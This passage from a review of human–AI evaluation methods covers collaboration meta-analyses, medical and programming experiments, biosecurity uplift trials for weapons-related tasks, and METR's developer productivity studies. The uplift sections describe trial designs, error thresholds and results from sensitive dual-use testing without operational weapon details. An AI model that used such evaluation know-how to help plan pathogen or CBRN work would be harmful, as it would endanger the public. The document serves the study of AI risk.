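The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the figures, and the analysis updates as new studies appear. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, much as in the earlier analysis.

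These two averages come from different sets of studies. Only 54 of 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the others can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done without them. The −0.35 average shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. The 0.53 average may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

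Pairs did better in experiments where they divided the work, which fits the earlier suggestion, although those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. The agents' reading seems reasonably reliable. A second AI from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

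### What gets lost between the model and the user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people alone, models alone and people chatting with a model on the same 396 multiple-choice questions. The questions, on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, came from MMLU, a standard test for language models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On high-school and college mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

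GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, 9 points when people used them, and 5 points when people had to try each question themselves first. A firm choosing between the two on their test scores alone would therefore greatly overestimate the advantage of the better one.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 cases in which a user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had got right 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these cases, so most of the errors didn't come from people ignoring good advice. Many users had asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the model needed. People did catch some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's. On balance, the models still helped. When people tried a question first and then used a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers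 and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones.

In this experiment, the AI-alone score also depended on how the researchers asked the models to answer. When the models had to reply with a single letter, their scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 points. When the models could answer freely, the average difference fell to 10 points.

A medical trial found a much larger loss when people and AI worked together. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than people without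 them.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and even when they did, users often left it out of their answers.

The models' 94.9% still depended on human help. Doctors had written the scenarios and included the details that mattered, and the models received the full text. A real patient with a headache wouldn't have a description like that to give them. The AI-alone arm measured what the models could do with a good description, much as the assistant in the consultant's case scores higher with a careful two-page brief. It does show that the models had the medical knowledge, and that questioning patients better might bring more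 of it out.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave difficult cases to 50 physicians. The physicians' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

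In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried a more structured procedure with 70 physicians, using cases and a marking scheme from the earlier trial. They showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case, and set up GPT-4 to compare its diagnosis with the physician's and comment on disagreements. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's opinion and 85% if they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Neither figure was reliably different from the scores of physicians using the AI, so there was still no synergy. The procedure seems to have recovered much of what physicians lost in the earlier trial, though comparing separate trials can't prove that.

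The gap also matters for safety. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should test human–AI teams more often, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. But Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models alone often beat the novices who were using them, so an evaluator who tested only novices with the model could miss what a more skilful user would get from it.

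### Solo ability and joint ability

Some people get much more out of an assistant than others who are equally good without it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) measures this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann estimate each person's ability separately for working alone and working with AI. Because their model accounts for difficulty, getting easy questions while using the AI doesn't inflate a person's estimated ability to work with it.

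In Riedl and Weidmann's data from 667 people, the ability to work alone and the ability to work with AI were distinct. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but not alone. People with high solo ability still had the best results overall, while those with low solo ability gained the most. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but the gains are relative to people working alone, so they don't show that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

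Some people work better with an assistant than others, which complicates the division of credit. A colleague might also score 40 alone but reach only 60 with the same assistant. The assistant's uplift is then 40 points for the consultant and 20 for the colleague, so no single uplift figure describes the assistant. The Shapley values are 35 for the consultant and 45 for the assistant in the first pair, and 25 for the colleague and 35 for the assistant in the second. The consultant's greater skill with the assistant adds 20 points, and the Shapley formula credits half of them to the assistant.

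### Experiments that found synergy

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave programming tasks to 45 students and recent graduates. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. That is a synergy of about 12 points, but the researchers had kept only the kinds of task that AI models almost always failed. People alone were therefore almost certain to do better than the AI alone, which made synergy equal to uplift. The result shows that an assistant can help with work it can't do alone, but not how common such work is.

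The researchers also ran a version of the AI-alone arm in which a person fixed procedural failures but gave no hints about the task. The share of tasks solved rose to only 2.89%, but the share of individual checks the programs passed rose from 19% to 30%, close to the 34% that people managed alone. How far the AI appears to lag behind people therefore depends partly on whether someone fixes its procedural failures.

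In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people deciding how much stock to order scored 0.534 with a language model's help, about 10% higher than the 0.484 in the better of the two solo conditions. A conventional planning algorithm advised both the person and the model even in the solo conditions, so the comparison shows the value of combining a person with a language model when a firm already has the algorithm.

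Some apparent synergy between people and AI may come simply from combining partners that approach a task differently. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups on a creative task. Mixed groups of people and AI agents scored 87.8, while groups of a single AI model scored about 65. Groups that combined two different AI models, without people, scored 72.8, so variety alone could account for roughly a third of the mixed groups' advantage.

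### Time, longer projects and newer models

A fair comparison also depends on how much time and how many attempts each arm gets. Luo and colleagues allowed an hour per task, and people working alone might have solved more with a whole day. The AI's success rate rose from 0.67% with one attempt to 3.11% with ten. Ten AI attempts may still cost less than an hour of a programmer's time, so giving each arm the same budget could produce a different result from giving each the same number of attempts.

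Scores can also fail to show how much effort the person put in. In *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026), collaborations with identical quality ratings differed widely in how much effort they required from the user. If the consultant spends ten hours on the joint report and could have had the assistant's own version in five minutes, the 30 points of synergy took almost ten extra hours of work. That time may be well spent if the report is for an important client, but wasted if it is an internal memo.

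Short questions are convenient because researchers can give the same ones to every arm of an experiment. ChatBench's users answered 13 in a row and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. On a three-month project, by contrast, a consultant would have time to learn where the assistant tends to go wrong, and an early mistake could spoil all the later work that depends on it. The AI-alone arm would also be hard to define, because someone has to talk to the client, and what the client says depends on the drafts so far.

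Real participants are also expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI models in place of users in early tests and saving real people for systems close to release. But the models are still poor substitutes. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients got better results than real people and only weakly predicted which cases real people would struggle with. Chang and colleagues did better by training a simulated user on real conversations, but its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions was only about 0.65.

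Results for a pair go out of date when the AI improves. ChatBench, the medical trial of the general public and Riedl and Weidmann's analysis all involved GPT-4o, while the agent that now reads papers for *AutoAnalysis* runs on the far newer GPT-6 Astra. If a new assistant scored 85 alone and 90 with the consultant, uplift would rise from 40 to 50. But synergy would fall from 30 to 5, and the consultant's Shapley value from 35 to 22.5, even though the consultant's ability had not changed. Luo and colleagues accept that whether a task needs collaboration is "model-relative".

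The AI-alone test is usually the easiest to repeat, since it needs no new participants. If a new model alone scores higher than the person and the old model did together, the old experiment no longer shows that a person improves the result. Only a new test of the person and the new model together can show whether a person still does.

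## Safety trials that withhold the AI from some participants

Evaluators usually run a human uplift trial to find out whether a model would help untrained people do something dangerous. One arm has the AI and the internet, and the other has only the internet. The trial works like the two-arm experiment on the consultant's report, except that nobody can test the dangerous task itself, and often most participants in both arms fail.

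### How a trial works

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They told participants what to produce but not how. They also supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, so the trial can't show whether a novice could have obtained either.

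The participants were 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests training both arms this way, because a course for the AI arm alone might also teach its members some biology. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the assignment.

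The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. In the internet arm, the researchers blocked chatbots, email, messaging and AI answers in search results. People in this arm could read discussion forums but not post. People in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help without them.

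The researchers graded the work without knowing who had done it. Participants labelled their samples with codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both arms before handing them over. Graders who expect AI to help might otherwise mark its users more generously. Blind grading also makes late changes to the rules less suspicious. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial, but before they knew which arm would benefit. The participants knew which arm they were in, because they could tell whether they had a chatbot to use.

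The last step is to compare the groups on an outcome chosen in advance, which in this trial was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three.

### A small effect in the laboratory and a large one on the computer

Other results from the laboratory trial were more favourable to AI. The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, although chance could explain the gap. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But people already knew their arm when they decided whether to keep attending, so those who stayed in one arm may have differed from those who stayed in the other.

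Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. They also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this combined analysis afterwards because so few people had finished.

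Zhang reports a much larger effect from a computer-based study published the same month. Ten people without a science background spent two months answering difficult biology questions, alternating between using several AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without AI. Overall accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it.

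The study's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate is based on an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 5% success rate is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, not the 21% that 4.16 times the accuracy would give. Accuracy with AI was therefore about three and a half times as high as without it.

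On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often outscored novices with AI, by 49% to 25% on a molecular biology test and by 61% to 42% on a set of laboratory research questions. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%.

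Part of the gap between the two studies' results comes from what they measure. A model can fully answer a question on a screen, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry out the steps by hand and notice when the cells look unhealthy. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see the work done.

The laboratory tasks also involved a chain of steps, so bad advice on one step can cancel most of the benefit of good advice on others. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of passing each of three steps, which gives a 6.4% chance of passing all three. If AI raises the chance to 60% on two steps but its bad advice lowers the third to 20%, the overall chance rises only to 7.2%. Something like this may have happened in the trial. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong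 materials for assembling pieces of DNA. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Zhang's study had a similar result on a long virology task. The researchers gave everyone the key published paper, and people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. AI may therefore have helped mainly by finding information, though this part of the study also had incomplete instructions and refusals from the models. Together, the two studies suggest that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers but only modestly improved their results in the lab.

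### Why a ratio alone misleads

Doubling a success rate of 2% means 20 more successes for every 1,000 people who try, while doubling a rate of 25% means 250 more. The odds ratio is about 2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, hard task | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Invented example, easier task | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 2.00 | 3.00 |
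| Laboratory trial, three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Laboratory trial, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Computer study, overall | about 5% | over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.5 | 4.16 |

A ratio also has a ceiling, which depends on how many people succeed at the task without AI. If 40% do, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, even if everyone with AI succeeds. A company that promised to act when its model tripled the success rate would never have to act because of results on that task. Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed. If two fewer people in Hong and colleagues' internet arm had finished, the ratio would have been 1.32 instead of 0.79.

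In 2025, Anthropic reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in a trial on planning to acquire biological weapons. The ratios don't show how well people did without the model. Zhang notes that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang also notes that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can move the average a lot.

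### Deciding how much uplift is too much

By April 2026, Anthropic was counting serious errors instead. In the main trial in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of error, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if protocols written with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 of these errors.

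The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 fatal errors, about a third fewer than the 6.6 averaged by ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. But even the best protocol had two fatal errors, so none would have worked. Readers can see this when errors are counted against a fixed limit, but not from a ratio alone.

The groups were still small, with only six people in the internet arm. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the people who later used its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, or the difference may be chance. Either way, a gap of one error between two groups means little.

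In its second trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to plan a catastrophe using Mythos Preview. The company would have been concerned if even one plan had been both workable and substantially improved by the model, and graders found none. This criterion can detect a single success that an average could hide. But the system card describes no group that worked without the model, so the graders had to judge the model's contribution from the finished plans.

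A much larger study avoids some of these weaknesses. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 non-experts, whom they call red teams. At least four experts from a panel of 67 graded each plan without knowing whether it had involved the model.

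The study had three arms. Participants in one arm planned with the model from the start, and those in another used only ordinary web search. Participants in the crossover arm planned with web search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. This let the researchers estimate how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

They counted the uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant increase in score of at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model, added filters and repeated the test, and found no material uplift. Experts had rated the model's instruction as expert-level in all four areas, so good instruction did not by itself produce materially better plans.

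The rule makes it hard to conclude that a model is dangerous. An increase in the estimated chance of success from 2% to 11% falls short of the required 10 percentage points, although the chance is more than five times as high. Requiring both comparisons to pass can also hide a real effect, because the model might help people start a plan without helping them improve one. The comparison for revised plans is also flawed because people who had only web search didn't return for a second day, so the improvement may come partly from the extra day's work.

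### When people in the no-AI arm use AI

Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task without AI and 50% with it, so the true effect is 20 points. If a quarter of the no-AI arm secretly uses AI, that arm's success rate rises to 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35%, and the measured effect falls to 50 − 35 = 15 points.

If the researchers know how many people used AI, they can correct for this:

effect of using AI = difference in results between the arms / difference in AI use between the arms

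Everyone in the AI arm used AI, as did a quarter of the other arm, so usage differed by 75 percentage points. The formula gives 15 / 0.75 = 20 points. It also works when some people in the AI arm don't use the assistant. If only 80% of them use it, their arm's success rate is 46%, the difference between the arms is 11 points, and 11 / (0.80 − 0.25) is again 20.

The formula assumes that researchers assigned people at random and that the assignment changes results only by changing who uses AI. The second assumption is false if people in the no-AI arm get discouraged or pick up tips from friends in the other arm. The formula also assumes that nobody uses AI only because the researchers told them not to.

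Even then, the formula gives the effect on people who follow their assignment, which may differ from the effect on everyone. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 40 points for the secret users and 13.3 points for everyone else, which still averages 20. The no-AI arm now succeeds 40% of the time, so the trial shows a 10-point difference and the formula gives 13.3. That figure leaves out the secret users, who gain the most and may also most resemble real attackers, since they were determined enough to break the rules.

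Researchers also need to measure AI use accurately. If a quarter of the arm used AI but only 10% of the arm admit it, the formula gives 15 / 0.9 = 16.7, which is too low. If the secret users used AI so rarely that they got only half the benefit, the trial shows 17.5 points and the formula gives 17.5 / 0.75 = 23.3, which is too high.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI tools, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had used AI constantly, correcting for it would enlarge the measured difference by only about 6%. Secret use can't explain the trial's result unless many more people used AI without admitting it. The correction also enlarges the margin of error by the same proportion, so it can't make an inconclusive trial conclusive.

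It is better to prevent participants from using AI they weren't assigned. Researchers can supply the devices, log what people do on them and keep the two arms in separate rooms, as Hong and colleagues did. Zhang's team logged every request to the models on its own platform but couldn't rule out that people used other models elsewhere. It may also become harder to recruit people willing to go without AI at all, since researchers running workplace studies already encounter developers who refuse to work without it.

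### Incentives, the control arm and what to report

The practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommended paying participants by the hour with bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers are likely to be highly motivated. But a bonus also gives people in the no-AI arm a reason to cheat. Most of the people who did the written tasks in Zhang's study received only an hourly wage, which removed that reason but may also have reduced their motivation to persist. This could bias the result in either direction, because bored participants may accept the AI's first answer if they have it and give up if they don't.

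Blocking chatbots no longer removes AI from the internet, because many web pages are now AI-written. Anthropic measures the risk from Mythos Preview against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising with every new model, but nobody can give participants the web as it was in 2023. Researchers can block the search engines and sites most affected by AI, but if they block too much, the control arm will have less help than people had in 2023, and the trial will overstate the uplift.

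*STREAM* is mainly a reporting standard for automated tests of models. It has 28 criteria, and a company's report gets one point for each it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The scoring doesn't cover uplift trials. The standard gives only preliminary advice on those, which is that evaluators should report how they chose the task and the participants, what training they gave, which models and safeguards they used, how they watched for cheating, and what size of effect their sample could detect.

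Under one of the 28 criteria, companies state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. This criterion would be just as useful for trials. The standard's sample report gives an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices as one such result. Stating the limit in percentage points avoids the problem with ratios, and registering it in advance prevents a company from changing it after seeing the data.

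### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the central tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. For a difference that large, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. But only 6.6% succeeded without AI, and a trial with so few successes has much less power.

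The researchers calculated afterwards that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase would require about 400 people in each arm. At up to 156 hours each, they would spend up to about 125,000 hours on the trial.

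The 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to about 17%, but they count against a much larger increase. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting results that would prevent much of the confusion. For this trial, it would read roughly: among novices attempting these laboratory tasks, eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models multiplied the completion rate by an estimated 0.79 compared with the internet alone, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, and applying this result to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence.

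The same guidelines recommend a stricter significance test for new claims about AI's effects, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. This is reasonable for productivity claims but a serious problem for safety trials, because keeping the same statistical power would take about 70% more participants, and a trial that can't recruit them is more likely to miss a real danger.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. It considers a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour more useful than a yes-or-no test, because no regulator or designer currently needs a single unambiguous answer. Such descriptions are valuable, and the finding that models often recommended the wrong materials explains more about the laboratory trial than its main result does. But Anthropic and Amazon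 both compare trial results with limits they set in advance, so they need to know how often their trials would miss a dangerous model.

Users' lack of skill with the AI can also produce a null result. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, although the work included judging cells by eye. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, but those who struggled may have asked for more help, which could hide a benefit from heavier use. Practitioners told the *STREAM* researchers that participants often use AI less than expected, and most thought that tests of a model's maximum capability should involve people who know how to use it.

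Finally, the models tested in a trial soon become outdated. The laboratory trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and its results appeared the following February. Two months later, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking improvement on its previous best model. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes shared libraries of standard tasks as one emerging solution. These would save evaluators from designing each trial from scratch, but evaluators would still have to recruit people and wait for them to do the work. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from the best models.

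### Asking experts instead

Because trials are slow and expensive, companies also rely on the judgement of people who have used the model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise on protecting crops from an invented disease. Five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in using language models. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

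Every team had the model, so the exercise can't confirm what sounds like an enormous uplift. It compared two teams that included plant-disease specialists with three that had general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, which suggests that the model made up for some missing expertise, but it's hard to say how much with five teams and no comparison group working without the model.

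The laboratory trial gives reasons to distrust people's guesses about what would have happened. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it was helping. Before the results were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

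Experts also disagree about how much the AI helps them. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4, the score for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search. An expert who tested Mythos Preview suggested that such judgments can be wrong because the model seemed most helpful in the fields users knew least about, where they are also least able to spot its mistakes.

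Experts can examine many more routes to harm than a trial can cover, and explain where a model goes wrong. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it gave optimistic plans and guessed at important quantities, and that users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors. These findings are good evidence of how the model helps users, but not of how much it helps them.

### When the model doesn't need the person

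In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, Anthropic also ran the model on its own five times. It averaged 4.0 fatal errors, compared with 4.3 for the people using it. The gap is too small to show that the model did better alone, but the results give no sign that the people improved on its work. On the practical virology test where novices with mid-2025 models scored 28%, Mythos Preview alone scored 57%.

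When novices using a model score lower than the model alone (negative synergy), the measured uplift is not an upper limit on the risk. If novices score 10 without the model and 30 with it, the measured uplift is 20. But if the model alone scores 70, a novice who submits its answer unchanged gains 60. When estimating risk, evaluators should at least use the higher of the novices' score with the model and the model's score alone.

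Laboratory work still needs a person to carry it out, so trials with novices remain informative there. When a model can complete a task entirely on a computer, the user's ability may hardly matter. The risk then depends more on how many people can get the model to attempt the task, how often it succeeds and how many copies they can run. A comparison between two groups of novices does not measure any of these factors.

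## Workplace experiments with and without AI

Employers can test an AI assistant on the work they care about, which evaluators of dangerous models can't do. They first have to choose whether to randomize access to the AI by task, by worker, or by whole team or firm.

### Tasks, workers or firms

Suppose 16 consultants each write 16 reports. In a task-level trial, a coin toss for each report decides whether the consultant may use the assistant. Each consultant works under both conditions, so a fast consultant shortens both average times and hardly affects the comparison. In a worker-level trial, eight consultants use the assistant for all their reports and the other eight for none, so one group may get the faster consultants by chance.

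The standard error shows how far chance typically moves the measured difference. For n consultants writing m reports each, half of them with AI, it is

task-level trial: √(4w² / nm)

worker-level trial: √(4(b² + w²/m) / n)

where w is the standard deviation of the hours one consultant takes for different reports, and b is the standard deviation of the consultants' own averages. If both are 5 hours and the AI saves everyone the same amount, the standard error is 0.6 hours in the task-level trial and 2.6 hours in the worker-level trial. The worker-level trial would need 272 consultants to be as precise as the task-level trial is with 16.

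A trial that assigns the assistant task by task can mismeasure the time saved, because the effects of using the assistant can carry over to tasks done without it. Suppose a report takes consultants 10 hours without the assistant and 8 with it. If they learn a better way to organise reports from the assistant, and after a few weeks their no-AI reports take only 9 hours, the trial finds a saving of 1 hour when the true saving is 2. If they get out of practice instead and their no-AI reports take 11 hours, it finds a saving of 3. A trial that assigns the assistant by worker avoids both errors, although someone with the assistant could still teach the better method to a colleague without it.

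| What the coin toss decides | What the result includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI for each task | Help with the tasks people submit | Lessons carried over to no-AI tasks, and changes in which tasks people choose |
| AI for each worker | Also learning, and a new choice of tasks | Changes that colleagues have to make together |
| AI for each team or firm | Also new meetings, handovers and jobs | Effects on customers and rival firms |

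### METR's first trial

Software suits task-level trials because developers keep lists of bugs to fix and features to add. In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group that tests what AI models can do, used such lists in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour.

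The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

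The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought they took 80 minutes with it when they had taken 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both arms of the trial. They misjudged AI's effect much more than the relative length of tasks, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

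Simply comparing the average times gives a slowdown of 34%. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be a little harder, judging by the forecasts made before the coin toss, and adjusting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%. This estimate is still imprecise because there were so few developers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, the AI couldn't inflate the amount of work they seemed to do. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same forecast duration. Those tasks took 19% longer, so a trial that measured productivity in lines per hour would have reported a gain of roughly a quarter.

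Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their projects and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about them. Cheating is an unlikely explanation, since only 3 of 54 recordings showed any. The researchers warn against concluding that AI slows down most programmers. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might well have been faster with AI.

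### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. In February, METR (2026) published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

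The first trial estimated a 19% slowdown with AI, and the second, less than a year later, estimated an 18% speed-up for the developers who returned. These results are weak evidence of a change that large, because six of the original 16 developers didn't return, the intervals of the two trials overlap, and neither new result rules out no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

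The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. A larger share of developers than before refused to do half their work without it, and one who did take part compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

The damage from withholding tasks depends on which ones developers withhold. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, and the developer withholds those three.

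| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks in the trial | 70 | 63 | 10% |
| Three withheld tasks | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| All ten tasks | 100 | 69 | 31% |

The trial measures a saving of 10%, but the true saving is 31%. Recruiting a thousand developers who behave like this would only make the 10% estimate more precise. If the developer withheld only one of the three tasks, the trial would measure 26%. Developers who refuse to take part distort the result in the same way. If the three out of ten who gain the most stay away, the trial measures only the other seven.

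METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If such a task were randomly assigned to be done without AI, the developer would have to work 18 extra hours, for which the first trial would have paid $2,700 and the second $900. METR believes that developers' higher expectations of AI explain most of the refusals, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

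Some developers in the trial submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. Suppose seven tasks take 10 hours each without AI and 9 with it, while three take 20 hours each without AI and 4 with it. If people finish everything, the averages are 13 and 7.5 hours, a saving of 42%. If they abandon the long tasks whenever they can't use AI, the no-AI average falls to 10 hours and the saving appears to be 25%. Adjusting for task length wouldn't correct this, because there would be no long tasks done without AI to compare with.

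Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. For example, suppose two tasks would each take an hour without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes explaining each task, the agent runs for 40 minutes, and the developer spends 10 minutes checking the result. A developer who explains the second task while the first agent runs can finish both in 70 minutes. Timing each task from start to finish gives an hour, so AI seems to save nothing. Counting only the developer's own 20 minutes per task gives a saving of 67%. But the developer finishes two hours' work in 70 minutes, a saving of 42%.

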